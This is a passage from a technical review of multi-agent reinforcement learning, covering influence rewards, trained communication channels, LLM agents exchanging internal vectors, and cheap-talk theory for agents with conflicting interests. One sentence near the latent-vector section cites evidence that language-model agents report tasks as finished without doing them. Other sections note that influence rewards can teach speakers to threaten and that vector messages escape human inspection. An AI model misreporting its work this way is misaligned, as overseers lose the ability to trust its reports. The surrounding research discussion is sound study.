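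The argument implies only that a competent listener does better by responding to the message than by ignoring it, given how the speaker behaves. The listener could still be worse off than it would be without the speaker. Suppose a speaker sends a warning symbol and then fines any agent that stays in the orchard. A listener that leaves loses a few apples but avoids a fine of 50, so it learns to obey, and the speaker earns its influence reward by making a threat. A message can also help its listener but harm the group, for example by revealing the last apple in a Harvest patch.

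Rewarding influence doesn't guarantee honesty either. Jaques and colleagues note that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable messages would lose influence over time, but that this may not hold in a single encounter. The speaker would also lose influence only if its listeners learn, because a listener that can't update its policy can't stop trusting a misleading speaker. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained language models mainly alongside models that changed slowly or not at all. It warns that a reward for persuasion may increase influence on behavior without making the resulting beliefs more truthful.

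### Rewarding useful influence

Even when agents share a reward, maximising the mutual information between their actions can lead to a poor outcome. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which two agents choose which animal to rescue. They receive a reward of 11 for rescuing A together, 7 for B and 5 for C. If one agent picks B or C at random and the other follows, the mutual information is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, and their average reward is 6. If they always rescue A, their reward is 11, but the mutual information is zero because their actions never vary.

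Li and colleagues therefore reward coordination only when it goes well. They store episodes with high returns separately. They reward mutual information between the state and the team's joint action when behavior resembles the good episodes, and penalise it when behavior resembles the bad ones. Sorting the episodes is essential, because when they fitted the measure only to episodes in which both agents rescued C, new agents learned to rescue C. In a pursuit task with 24 predators, agents learned to cooperate only with this method and with VM3-AC, which maximises mutual information between agents' actions. VM3-AC took three times as long. The weights on the reward and the penalty still need tuning for each task.

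A related problem is that an agent earns no influence reward once it settles on a single action, even if that action is the best one. *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation of Transfer Empowerment* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2022) instead rewards potential influence, the highest mutual information that any policy of the influencer could achieve, given how the co-player responds. In the example with the approaching co-player, potential influence is 0.37 nats however often the influencer moves.

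They tested this on tasks in which a speaker guides a listener to a target, measuring the listener's average distance from it. In the hardest task, the distance was 0.44 with potential influence, 0.52 with no added reward, and 1.08 with the reward of Jaques and colleagues. But in the easiest task, agents with no added reward did best, at 0.22, against 0.41 and 0.72 for the other two. The averages come from only three training runs. The agents with the reward of Jaques and colleagues also trained without the centralised critic that the others had, so their different results may not be due to the reward alone.

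Both methods measure influence on what agents do. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, measure influence on where a co-player ends up and what that is worth to it. Their aim is exploration, meaning the search for rewards that agents rarely find by chance. The first of their two rewards, EITI, compares how likely the co-player's next state $s_j'$ was with and without taking agent $i$'s state and action into account:

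$$\ln\frac{p(s_j'\mid s_i,s_j,a^i,a^j)}{p(s_j'\mid s_j,a^j)}.$$

The second, EDTI, takes the co-player's value into account. Leaving out a term for the co-player's own curiosity, it is

$$\gamma\left(1-\frac{p(s_j'\mid s_j,a^j)}{p(s_j'\mid s_i,s_j,a^i,a^j)}\right)V_j(s').$$

Suppose a co-player can pass through a door only while agent $i$ stands on a switch, and agent $i$ stands there a tenth of the time. When the co-player gets through, EITI gives agent $i$ a reward of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3, regardless of what is behind the door. EDTI gives a reward of $0.9\,\gamma V_j$, which is zero if the room beyond is worthless.

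EITI and EDTI differed in a maze with four rooms, only one of which led to a reward. After 7,400 updates, EITI still treated the doors to all three far rooms alike, while EDTI distinguished the useful one. When every interaction was useful, EITI did better because EDTI had to learn the values first. In a simpler two-room maze, agents trained with either method learned to hold the door open for a partner, but agents trained with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues plus a curiosity bonus did not. EDTI needs the co-players' states, actions and value estimates during training, so it suits a team built by one designer.

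Other work also focuses on exploration but rewards different things. *MIR* (2025) rewards an agent for actions that lead its teammates to new observations. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) rewards each agent for what it adds to the team's joint exploration, because agents with separate rewards often explore the same things. *PIMAEX* (Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues, 2025) combines influence on a co-player's policy and influence on its value in one formula, but its experiments used only three seeds in one small task.

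### Focusing influence on one target

Agents may also spread their influence too thinly to achieve anything. In a task called Push-2-Box, two agents share a room with two boxes, and a box barely moves unless both push it. They earn 100 if a box reaches the wall and lose 1 if they run out of time, so they get no reward for partial progress. In *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Lee and Han (2025) reward agents for persistently changing the same part of the environment, especially a part that rarely changes.

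They describe the state as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of each box, and train a network $\hat s$ to predict the next state. The team's influence on number $d$ is

$$\mathrm{Inf}^d_t=\sum_i\Big(\big|\hat s^d_{t+1}(s_t,\mathbf a_t)-s^d_t\big|-\mathbb E_{\tilde a^i}\big|\hat s^d_{t+1}(s_t,\tilde a^i,a^{-i}_t)-s^d_t\big|\Big),$$

where $\tilde a^i$ is a random action. Each term compares the predicted change with the change expected if agent $i$ had acted at random. A running total, $e^d_t=\gamma e^d_{t-1}+\mathrm{Inf}^d_t$, records how much the team has recently influenced $d$. The added reward is

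$$r_t^{\mathrm{FIM}}=\sum_d w_d\,\mathrm{Inf}^d_t\,\max(e^d_{t-1},1).$$

The weight $w_d$ is larger for numbers whose changes have varied less so far. Box positions therefore get more weight than the agents' own positions, which change constantly.

Suppose two agents together push a box one unit, and a random action would have been the right push a quarter of the time. Each agent contributes $1-0.25=0.75$, for a total influence of 1.5. Without the weight, the first push earns 1.5, the second 2.25 and, at $\gamma=0.99$, the third 4.48. If the agents then switch to the other box, they start again at 1.5, so they earn more by continuing to push the same one. Pushing the box back counts as much as pushing it forwards, so only the environment's reward favours reaching the wall.

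Park and colleagues added this reward to the team-training method QMIX. In Push-2-Box, the combination was the only method that solved the task, and it failed when they removed either the running total or the weights. LAIES, an earlier method that rewards influence on parts of the state chosen by the designer, failed even though it targeted the same box positions. The new method also had the highest success rates in StarCraft battles and simulated football, where the agents received a reward only for the final result. In one StarCraft battle, the enemies' health got large weights, and the agents learned to attack one enemy at a time until it died.

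Park and colleagues tuned their own method on these tasks but ran the others from their developers' published code, which may account for part of their method's lead. They also didn't compare it with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. The two rewards measure different things, because an agent can earn the new one by pushing a box even if no co-player changes its behavior. The new reward is therefore better suited to a team that already shares a reward but can't find a difficult joint action than to agents with conflicting interests.

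## Adding a communication channel and training it

Agents that share a goal but lack information can get it from one another through a message channel. The designer must decide who can send messages to whom and when, what the messages contain and what form they take, and how senders learn what to say. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (Zhu, Dastani and Wang, 2022) divides these decisions further, into nine. In most of this work, all agents receive the same reward, so no sender gains by misleading its teammates.

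### Who speaks, when, and about what

The simplest arrangement is for everyone to broadcast to everyone. In CommNet, an early system of this kind, agent $i$ receives the average of the other agents' internal network states $h^j$:

$$c^i=\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j\ne i}h^j.$$

The average stays the same size regardless of the number of agents, but it weights every agent's message equally. If one of ten agents sees an enemy, its message makes up only a ninth of the average each teammate receives.

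TarMAC lets the receiver weight the messages. Each sender attaches a signature $k^j$ to its content $v^j$, and the receiver compares the signatures with a query $q^i$ computed from its own situation. Leaving out a scaling constant,

$$c^i=\sum_j\alpha^{ij}v^j,\qquad \alpha^{ij}=\frac{e^{q^i\cdot k^j}}{\sum_l e^{q^i\cdot k^l}}.$$

If the scout's signature scores 4 against the query and eight others score 0, the scout's message gets 87% of the weight.

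In both systems, every agent transmits at every step. IC3Net adds a gate that lets each agent decide whether to send its message to everyone or to nobody. It also gives each agent its own reward, so designers can use it when agents' interests differ. Zhu and colleagues report that in competitive tests, opponents learned to stop communicating to avoid being exploited. Other systems ration a limited channel. SchedNet selects a few agents to speak at each step, ETCNet penalises sending, and TMC holds back messages that resemble recent ones.

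A message can contain an observation, a plan or advice on what to do. Sending advice is called action advising, and typically an experienced agent advises one that is still learning. Advice is short, since three bits can name any of eight actions, and the receiver doesn't have to work out a good response itself. In the earlier example, where B must match a hidden state that only A sees, one bit works equally well whether it means "the state is left" or "choose left". But when the receiver has information of its own, advice suits a sender that knows the receiver's situation. If B can see that the left door is jammed, advice to take it is useless, while a report of what lies behind each door would let B pick the best one that opens.

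### Why reward alone gives the sender a weak signal

Suppose A and B are untrained. B ignores the message and guesses, so A earns 5 on average whichever symbol it sends. Both symbols therefore have an advantage of zero, and A has nothing to learn from. B can't learn to use the messages either, because A's symbols don't yet depend on the state.

Chance can break the deadlock, but slowly. Suppose B happens to choose left 52% of the time after symbol 1 and 48% of the time after symbol 0. When the state is left, sending symbol 1 then earns 5.2 on average and sending symbol 0 earns 4.8. Each reward is either 0 or 10, so A needs about 1,250 trials of each symbol in that state before the difference reaches twice its standard error, and B's behavior keeps changing in the meantime. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*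 that if the receiver misreads a useful message, the low reward discourages the sender from trying it again.

### Reinforced and differentiable messages

Foerster and colleagues compared reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), which has this weakness, with differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), which largely avoids it. Both use deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the return $Q$ of each option and the agent usually takes the one with the highest estimate.

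RIAL treats a message as one more action:

1. The agent's network takes in its observation, the messages it has just received, its memory, and its own last action and message.
2. The network outputs an estimate for each action and, separately, for each message. With 5 actions and 16 messages, it needs 21 outputs, whereas estimates for every pair would take 80.
3. The agent picks the action and the message with the highest estimates, except for a 5% chance of choosing at random.
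4. Training moves the estimates for the chosen action and message towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next option.

The sender never learns how the receiver used the message, only what the team earned. DIAL supplies the missing feedback by connecting the agents' networks during training:

1. The sender outputs a real number $m$ for each bit of the message.
2. A unit between the agents adds random noise $\epsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1, giving $\hat m=1/(1+e^{-(m+\epsilon)})$.
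3. The receiver takes $\hat m$ as an input, chooses an action and predicts its return, $Q^j$. Training compares the prediction with the target $y$ from step 4 of RIAL.
4. The gradient of the squared error runs back through the channel into the sender's parameters:

$$\frac{\partial (y-Q^j)^2}{\partial\theta^i}=-2\,(y-Q^j)\,\frac{\partial Q^j}{\partial\hat m}\,\frac{\partial\hat m}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial\theta^i}.$$

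5. After training, the unit sends 1 if $m$ is above zero and 0 otherwise, and no gradient passes between the agents.

In the example with A and B, B is still guessing and predicts a return of 5 for either choice. Suppose B's untrained network happens to raise its prediction for left by 0.1 per unit of $\hat m$ and lower its prediction for right by the same amount. When the state is left and B chooses left, it earns 10, so the error $y-Q^j$ is 5 and the upward push on $\hat m$ is $2\times5\times0.1=1$. If B chooses right instead, it earns 0, and the push is again upward, at $2\times(-5)\times(-0.1)=1$. When the state is right, both choices push $\hat m$ down. Every episode therefore moves A towards the same code, while under RIAL the rewards from B's two guesses cancel.

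The sender learns to make the receiver's predictions accurate. This raises the team's return because the receiver uses those predictions to choose its actions. The method requires centralised training, with access to the internals of every network.

The noise keeps the sender from packing several facts into the decimals of a single number, where they would be lost when the real channel cuts the message to one bit. Foerster and colleagues usually set $\sigma$ to 2. If the sender outputs $m=0.5$, noise of one standard deviation can move $\hat m$ as low as 0.18 or as high as 0.92. At $m=6$, the same noise leaves $\hat m$ above 0.98. The sender therefore learns to use values far from zero, where cutting the message to one bit changes it little.

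### The switch riddle and the image games

The first test was a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, may flip it, and may declare that everyone has visited the room. The group receives a reward of 1 for a correct declaration and −1 for a false one. The game lasted at most six days with three prisoners and at most ten with four. In the four-prisoner game, a single agent had $4^{88572}$ possible policies.

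With three prisoners, RIAL and DIAL both found an optimal policy within 5,000 episodes, and DIAL found it much sooner when the agents shared one network. From day two, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had already visited, so a third visitor knew when to declare. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network did best. RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents that couldn't communicate, which suggests that it is hard for two learners to arrive at the same code independently.

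In the image games, each of two agents saw a picture of a handwritten digit and had to act on the digit its partner saw. In one game, each agent sent one bit per step and had to name its partner's digit at the fifth step, earning 0.5 for each correct answer. Each agent received four bits before answering, the minimum needed to distinguish ten digits. DIAL reached optimal performance by learning a binary code for the digits, while RIAL failed to learn. In the other game, a single bit could convey either the digit's colour or whether it was odd or even, and the odd-or-even information was worth twice as much. DIAL did far better than RIAL, which kept switching between poor codes, and agents without messages stayed at zero reward.

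These were the first deep reinforcement learning agents to develop codes from sequences and raw images, and many later systems pass gradients between agents in the same way. But the teams had two to four members, the messages were tiny, and the agents had no partners outside their team.

### Noise and limited bandwidth

A code that works in training can fail when the channel is narrower or less reliable in use. In the digit game, Foerster and colleagues trained agents with weak noise ($\sigma=0.5$) and a one-bit channel. The agents lost about 30% of their training performance once the unit reduced each message to a single bit, because they had been sending more than one bit of information during training. Agents allowed four bits lost no performance because they did not need to exceed the channel's capacity.

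*An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues, 2022) compares five ways of converting messages to bits. Four add noise during training. The fifth, the straight-through estimator, sends noise-free bits from the start and computes the gradient as if it had not rounded anything. In one task, five agents each received a number from 0 to 255 and had to decide whether all five numbers were the same. The straight-through estimator scored 4.97 out of 5 and came close to that after 5,000 training iterations. The noisy methods took more than 60,000 iterations to reach scores between 4.59 and 4.76.

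The ranking reversed on an unreliable channel. Ten agents each had three bits to send a 0 or a 1, but half the time the channel flipped one of the bits. A team can correct for this by sending 000 for one value and 111 for the other, since two of the three bits will still be correct after a single error. All four noisy methods found such codes and scored at least 9.84 out of 10. The straight-through estimator scored 5.14, about what guessing would score. Vanneste and colleagues suggest that noise in training made the noisy methods' codes robust. A designer who expects errors should use one of these methods and include realistic errors in the training environment.

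### When the agents must first find the channel

In most systems, the channel is always open and the agents know about it. Real channels often depend on position. Two satellites, for example, may be able to exchange laser signals only when they are in line of sight. *Cheap Talk Discovery and Utilization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lo, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2023) studies this problem in a maze. A sender knows which of two exits is correct, and a receiver in another room has to leave by one of them. The sender's hints get through only if both agents are in working phone booths. The right exit gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −0.5, so guessing yields 0.25 on average.

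Neither agent has a reason to enter a booth until they share a code, but they can only develop one inside the booths. Lo and colleagues therefore split the task into two stages. In the first, they add a reward for the mutual information between the sender's action and the receiver's next observation, $I(A^1;O^2)$. This information is zero outside the booths, because the receiver sees the same thing whatever the sender does. It is $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats, with two equally likely hints and a perfect line, and falls to 0.35 if the line drops half the hints. They also include it in the training loss so that the sender learns to use the hints once it reaches a booth.

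During this stage, the agents should not settle on what the hints mean, since they may later have to adapt to a different channel. Lo and colleagues therefore train them with off-belief learning, in which each agent interprets its partner's past actions as if they had been random. In the second stage, the agents learn a code with DIAL.

The sender learned to reach the booth in the fewest possible steps. Five other methods never found the booth within the time limit and stayed at 0.25. One of them was the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues, which gives no guidance where messages have no effect. The two-stage method earned significantly more than guessing only when it included both the information reward and DIAL. In a maze with several booths, the information reward also led the sender to a reliable booth, while a fixed bonus for reaching any working booth led it to a nearer one that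 dropped half its messages.

Computing the information reward requires a simulator in which the designer can try each of the sender's actions and see what the receiver would observe. The designer also has to choose when to switch stages. Lo and colleagues show that discovery needs its own incentive, but their method is not finished, since they tested it on only one small maze family with two agents.

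### Plans instead of observations

Designers increasingly decide in advance what a message should contain. Sharing every observation may be best in theory, but an agent has to learn what to do with all that input. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) had agents send their intentions. Two agents on a grid had to occupy two different goals, and each could see only objects within two cells. Before sending a message, an agent imagined its next three steps, using its own policy and a learned model of how its situation would change. Another network condensed these steps into eight symbols, each with eight possible values.

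| Success rate | 10 × 10 grid | 15 × 15 grid |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| One learned bit, meaning left open | 30.8% | 12.2% |
| Summary of the plan | 99.9% | 96.5% |

The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of sending plans, because a plan message carried 24 bits and the learned message only one. Hill and colleagues tried larger learned messages, but almost none of those agents succeeded in even 1% of episodes, so the larger channel made learning harder. The agents without messages, which scored zero, had probably failed to learn the task at all. They had 200 steps to search 100 cells and could see a teammate that was already on a goal, so a competent team should sometimes succeed even without messages.

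The agents hardly used the learned bit. On a smaller grid, Hill and colleagues replaced every message with a zero after training, and success fell only from 89.4% to 88.6% when agents could see the whole grid and from 31.9% to 30.3% when they couldn't. Yet the messages had appeared to influence the receiver's actions, with one agent moving up 13.5% of the time after a 0 and 4.5% of the time after a 1. A correlation between messages and actions is therefore poor evidence that a channel helps. Hill and colleagues report no such test for the plan messages, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the messages rather than the added networks.

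### Protocols written by a language model

A language model can also decide what agents should send. Bae, Park and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, gave GPT-4.1 a description of the task and of each number in the agents' observations, and asked it for a program that turns observations into messages. It then revised the program twice:

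1. A separate network tries to reconstruct the full state from each agent's history and incoming messages. The language model sees which parts the agents can't recover and adds information about them.
2. The language model then sees which parts some agents recover much better than others, and adds what the less informed agents need.

The language model plays no part once the program is finished. The agents train with the finished program and learn to compress its messages.

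In one StarCraft battle, ten suicide units had to converge on an enemy that only a flying scout could see. The first program sent the enemy's position relative to the scout, which was useless to a unit that didn't know where the scout was. The first revision added the scout's position and recent history, and the second added a fixed reference point and labels for the teammates each agent could see. Across four such battles, the average win rate rose from 68.5% with the first program to 77.8% with the first revision and 82.9% with the second.

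Bae and colleagues also tested battles in which the types and positions of the units changed every time. They measured win rates after three million steps of training:

| | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| No messages (QMIX) | 62% | 48% | 35% |
| All observations shared | 18% | 17% | 7% |
| TarMAC | 30% | 23% | 15% |
| MAIC, which adjusts teammates' value estimates | 64% | 52% | 39% |
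| True state given to every agent | 65% | 56% | 40% |
| Program written by the language model | 68% | 58% | 42% |

Agents that shared everything did much worse than agents that didn't communicate, and so did agents using TarMAC. Agents with larger inputs take longer to learn, so more training might narrow the gap, but a designer can't assume that adding a channel is harmless. Agents using the program did 6 to 10 points better than agents that didn't communicate. They also did better than agents that knew the true state, but that difference is within the variation between runs.

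Part of the gain came from the training method. When Bae and colleagues removed a loss term that makes agents discard redundant information, the average win rate in the first set of battles fell from 82.9% to 66.5%, a larger drop than when they went back to the first program. However, they report that the program's messages outperformed other message designs under the same training. Weaker language models did nearly as well, averaging about 80% or more, and so did a much shorter task description. The method still requires observations whose numbers have known meanings, so it can't yet use raw images.

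### Learned codes and human-defined language

A designer can also fix the vocabulary. For each of five tasks, Toquebiau, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Language-Augmented Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a rule-based program that describes what an agent sees, for example "Prey North", using a vocabulary of 6 to 11 words. While learning the task by policy gradient, each agent also learned to describe its own observations correctly and to match descriptions with situations.

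These agents outperformed three kinds of agents with learned codes in all five tasks, over seven runs each. Their messages were also shorter, averaging 1.19 words. That is about four bits even with the largest vocabulary, while the learned codes used two or four real numbers. Sending descriptions worked better than sending raw observations, so leaving information out helped here too.

Some of the benefit came from the language training rather than from communication. In a hunting task, agents that learned to describe what they saw but never sent a message did better than silent agents without that training. Describing observations apparently taught them which features mattered. A fair test of a language channel therefore has to compare agents that have the channel with agents that had the same language training but no channel.

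Toquebiau and colleagues tested how the agents worked with new partners by forming teams of four from up to four separate training runs. Agents with learned codes did clearly worse as the teams became more mixed, because each run had developed its own code and its own habits of coordination. Agents that used words declined only moderately and had the highest success rate in every mix. One of the learned codes had been trained to resemble the descriptions numerically, but the agents using it declined like those with other learned codes.

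People could also send messages to the agents. When the researchers inserted a message such as "Prey North", agents generally moved north more often, though their response to "Prey West" was less clear because they already tended to move that way. But all the partners had learned the same vocabulary from the same program, for the same task, so the experiment shows the value of a shared convention and not an ability to understand partners trained differently. The method also required a hand-written program for each task, which a learned code doesn't need.

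### Language models that exchange internal vectors

Agents built on language models have a shared language from the start and usually exchange text. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Why do AI agents communicate in human language?*, argue that this is a poor choice for machines. A model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, and many different states lead to the same sentence, so a receiver can't recover the original state from the text. The resulting errors may accumulate over a long exchange.

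Text loses information, but that matters only if the receiver needs what is lost. The experiments with small agents show that a few well-chosen words can work better than a full observation, and a longer text can carry more detail. The stronger argument against text is the computation it requires, because the sender has to generate it token by token and the receiver has to process it again.

*Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen works, up to July 2026, most of which let language-model agents pass each other internal vectors instead of text. The sender can pass a blend of word vectors that reflects all the candidates for its next word. It can also pass the hidden state of one of its layers, which the receiver adds to its own. Or it can pass its key-value cache, the intermediate results that a model stores for every token it has processed, so that the receiver can continue as if it had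 processed the same text.

In the results Liu collects, adding hidden states improved accuracy by up to 27% over text, and another method cut the time for long contexts by a factor of up to 24. These are best cases from different models, tasks and hardware, and Liu warns against ranking them. Most of the methods assume both agents run the same model. One method that connects different models through trained layers gained only 0.38% over its comparison method on five benchmarks and 2.92% on three less familiar ones.

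Passing vectors saves time only if the whole transfer takes less time than generating and reprocessing the text. Liu divides the transfer into setting it up, moving the data, translating the vectors and inserting them into the receiver. Moving $D$ megabytes over a link that carries $W$ megabytes per second takes $D/W$ seconds, so a cache of 500 megabytes needs 5 seconds at 100 megabytes per second. At that speed, the transfer would save time on a small device that Liu cites, which needed 15.7 seconds to reprocess a context of about 4,000 tokens, but not on a server that can do the same work in under a second.

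Vectors can also contain errors that nobody can find by reading the messages. Two models may use vectors of the same length but with different meanings, stored positions may not match the receiver's text, and data left over from an earlier session may affect later answers. Text is easier to inspect, but it can still be false. Zhou and colleagues cite evidence that language-model agents sometimes report a task as finished without having done it.

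Vectors are worth testing against text when one party owns all the agents and they run copies of one model on a fast connection. Text is safer when the agents have different owners or people must supervise the exchange. Liu also proposes a hybrid that sends a short readable statement with the vectors and links the two with a cryptographic check. This check can detect changes made in transit, but not a harmful message from a genuine sender.

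## Checking messages when interests conflict

A genuine sender can still send a false message. When agents' interests differ, messages that don't directly affect rewards may carry no information. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player wants the other player to cooperate whether or not it plans to cooperate itself. It would therefore promise to cooperate in either case, so the promise reveals nothing unless something enforces it. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (2019), Lowe, Foerster and colleagues gave two learning agents a message channel in this game. Both agents ended up defecting, and their messages had no relation to their actions.

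Cheap talk can inform a receiver only if the sender prefers different responses in different situations and the receiver's preferences vary similarly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that game theorists ask whether informative talk is self-enforcing, while reinforcement learning researchers ask whether agents will learn it in training. A designer needs to ask both questions, because the sender and receiver may never learn a code that would benefit them both.

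### How much a biased sender can reveal

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its simplest version, a sender sees a state $\theta$, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sender then sends a message, which doesn't itself change either agent's loss, and the receiver chooses an action $a$. The receiver loses $(a-\theta)^2$ and the sender loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$, so the sender's ideal action is always $b$ higher than the receiver's. Both agents know this bias $b$.

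A sender won't report the state exactly if it wants the receiver to act as though the state were $b$ higher than it is. If the receiver believed every report, the sender would add $b$ to the true state. A receiver that expected this would subtract $b$, and the sender would then add more. Crawford and Sobel prove that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals the state lies in.

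The lengths of the intervals follow from the sender's incentives. The receiver's best response to learning an interval is its midpoint, so $a_i=(\theta_{i-1}+\theta_i)/2$. In a state $\theta_i$ on the border between two intervals, the sender must be indifferent between the two resulting actions, which means its preferred action lies halfway between them:

$$\theta_i+b=\frac{a_i+a_{i+1}}{2}\quad\Rightarrow\quad \theta_{i+1}-\theta_i=(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1})+4b.$$

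Each interval is therefore $4b$ longer than the one below it. If there are $N$ intervals and the lowest has length $\ell$, the lengths add up to $N\ell+2N(N-1)b=1$. Since $\ell$ must be positive, $N$ distinct messages are possible only if

$$2N(N-1)b<1.$$

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) works through the case $b=0.1$. Two messages are possible because $2\times2\times1\times0.1=0.4$ is less than 1, but three are not because $2\times3\times2\times0.1=1.2$ is greater than 1. The lowest interval has length $(1-0.4)/2=0.3$, so the sender in effect reports whether the state is below or above 0.3. The receiver responds with 0.15 or 0.65. When the state is 0.3, the sender would like an action of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses.

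Both agents gain from this coarse code. The receiver's average loss falls from 0.083 without messages to 0.031, and the sender's from 0.093 to 0.041. A bias of 0.01 would allow seven messages. At $b=0.25$ or more, the lower of two intervals would have no length, so the sender can convey nothing. Even with a small bias, there is also an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores all messages and the sender has no reason to make them informative.

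Channel errors can help when interests conflict, though they only do harm in a team with a common reward. Blume and colleagues let a message turn into a random one with a small probability. The receiver can't tell when this has happened, so it responds to a "low" message with a slightly higher action, which is closer to what the sender wants. At a bias of $b=0.1$, an error rate of 1 in 126 makes three messages possible and lowers the receiver's loss from 0.0308 to 0.0300. The gain is tiny, but with a bias between 0.25 and 0.5, errors make some communication possible where there would otherwise be none.

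### A sender that learns

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replace the rational sender with one that learns its messages by Q-learning. The receiver knows the sender's current policy at every step and responds optimally. When the two agents want the same action, learning leads to an informative code even if the sender starts with meaningless messages. In the baseline case, any code the sender settles on achieves at least 98% of the possible gain from communication.

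The sender usually falls slightly short of full disclosure because it keeps trying random messages in order to learn. The receiver responds cautiously because any message might be one of these experiments, so the sender learns to exaggerate.

When the sender is biased, learning never converges, and even Crawford and Sobel's intervals are unstable. In simulations, the sender used a single message for all states above some threshold. Below it, nearly every state had its own message. The meanings of these messages kept shifting because in each state the sender gained by using the message for the next higher state. Yet both agents did better than in the best equilibrium of the original model.

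This result relies on a receiver that always knows what the messages currently mean. A receiver that adapted more slowly would interpret an inflated message by its old meaning and choose too high an action. Calvano and colleagues mention simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learn and still exchange substantial information, so communication doesn't always require perfect knowledge.

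### Do selfish agents learn to talk?

For some years, experiments suggested that agents with conflicting interests don't learn to exchange useful messages. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) had two agents divide a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, with up to five of each. Each agent had its own private values, from 0 to 10, for each kind of item. The agents took turns proposing a division until one accepted the other's latest proposal. If they didn't agree within a random limit of 4 to 10 turns, both got nothing. Their interests conflicted only in part, because an agent could trade items it valued little for ones it valued more.

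The agents had up to two channels. One showed each proposal to the other agent, and a proposal was binding once accepted. The other, the linguistic channel, carried strings of symbols with no fixed meaning. When only the linguistic channel was open, the proposals stayed hidden, so an agent had to accept a division without seeing it. Cao and colleagues trained selfish agents on their own rewards and prosocial agents on the sum of both, then measured the joint reward as a fraction of the maximum:

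| | No channel | Linguistic only | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

Selfish agents learned to compromise when they could see proposals, but the linguistic channel alone gave them no benefit. Prosocial agents did best with that channel alone. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the agents' private values from their messages, where guessing by chance would be right 20% of the time. For prosocial agents, the classifier got 81% of the second agent's values right but only 26% of the first agent's, as one agent had become the speaker and the other the listener. For selfish agents, it got 21% and 25% right, and most of their messages repeated one symbol.

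For selfish agents, the classifier also predicted the accepted proposal correctly 94% of the time. It was equally accurate when given only the item pool, because these agents asked for everything, so this accuracy is not evidence of communication.

Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is necessary for language to emerge. They cited Crawford and Sobel as showing that we should expect no communication once interests diverge by a finite amount. That misstates the theory, which allows two messages at $b=0.1$ and rules out communication only from $b=0.25$. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also presented their finding as confirming game theory, and mentioned similar negative results in social dilemmas.

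*Emergent Communication under Competition* (Noukhovitch et al., 2021) tested a range of conflicts between a sender and a receiver. The sender sees its target on a circle and sends a message, and the receiver then picks a point. The receiver's target lies $b$ degrees from the sender's, and each agent wants the point to be close to its own target. If the receiver has to guess, each agent misses by 90° on average. The two distances always add up to at least $b$, and to exactly $b$ if the point lies between the targets. At $b=60°$, for example, a point midway between the targets is only 30° from each, so both agents can gain from communicating. At $b=180°$, the distances add up to 180° wherever the point is, so one agent can gain only if the other loses.

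Agents trained with standard algorithms learned to communicate when their interests partly conflicted, and they communicated more when their interests were better aligned. Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish communication from manipulation, in which one agent uses the exchange at the other's expense. Comparing each agent's average miss with 90°, the average miss from guessing, shows which has occurred. A receiver that has fully adapted to the sender can always ignore the message and guess, so one that misses by more than 90° on average has probably not adapted to the sender's current code.

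Noukhovitch and colleagues also returned to the negotiation game, where they failed to reproduce Cao and colleagues' result for the linguistic channel, partly because of the game's rules. The first agent does better if its proposals stay hidden, because it can then ask for everything, whereas an honest message would give its co-player a reason to refuse. When the researchers changed the rule for ending the negotiation, selfish agents learned to communicate. So if selfish agents leave a channel unused, the designer should first check whether the sender would gain from being understood.

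### Testing whether agents use a channel

Lowe and colleagues distinguish two requirements for communication: positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend statistically on what it observed or did, and positive listening, where a message changes what its receiver does.

An agent can send informative messages that no other agent uses. Suppose agents A and B both see a light that is red or green with equal probability. A sends 1 for red and 0 for green, while B goes left for red and right for green. A's message has the maximum possible mutual information, 0.69 nats, with both the light and B's action. But B responds only to the light, so if an experimenter changes the 1 to a 0 while the light stays red, B still goes left.

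Lowe and colleagues trained agents on simple games whose payoffs changed randomly every round. Both agents saw all the payoffs and could exchange messages before acting. One agent's messages clearly indicated its next action, and in games with two actions per agent, the mutual information between message and action was 0.20 nats. It was still 0.20 when the researchers replaced every message with a random symbol before delivery, so the pattern could not have arisen because messages were useful. It arose because the same internal network layers fed both the action and the message. With separate networks for each, the mutual information fell to 0.03 nats.

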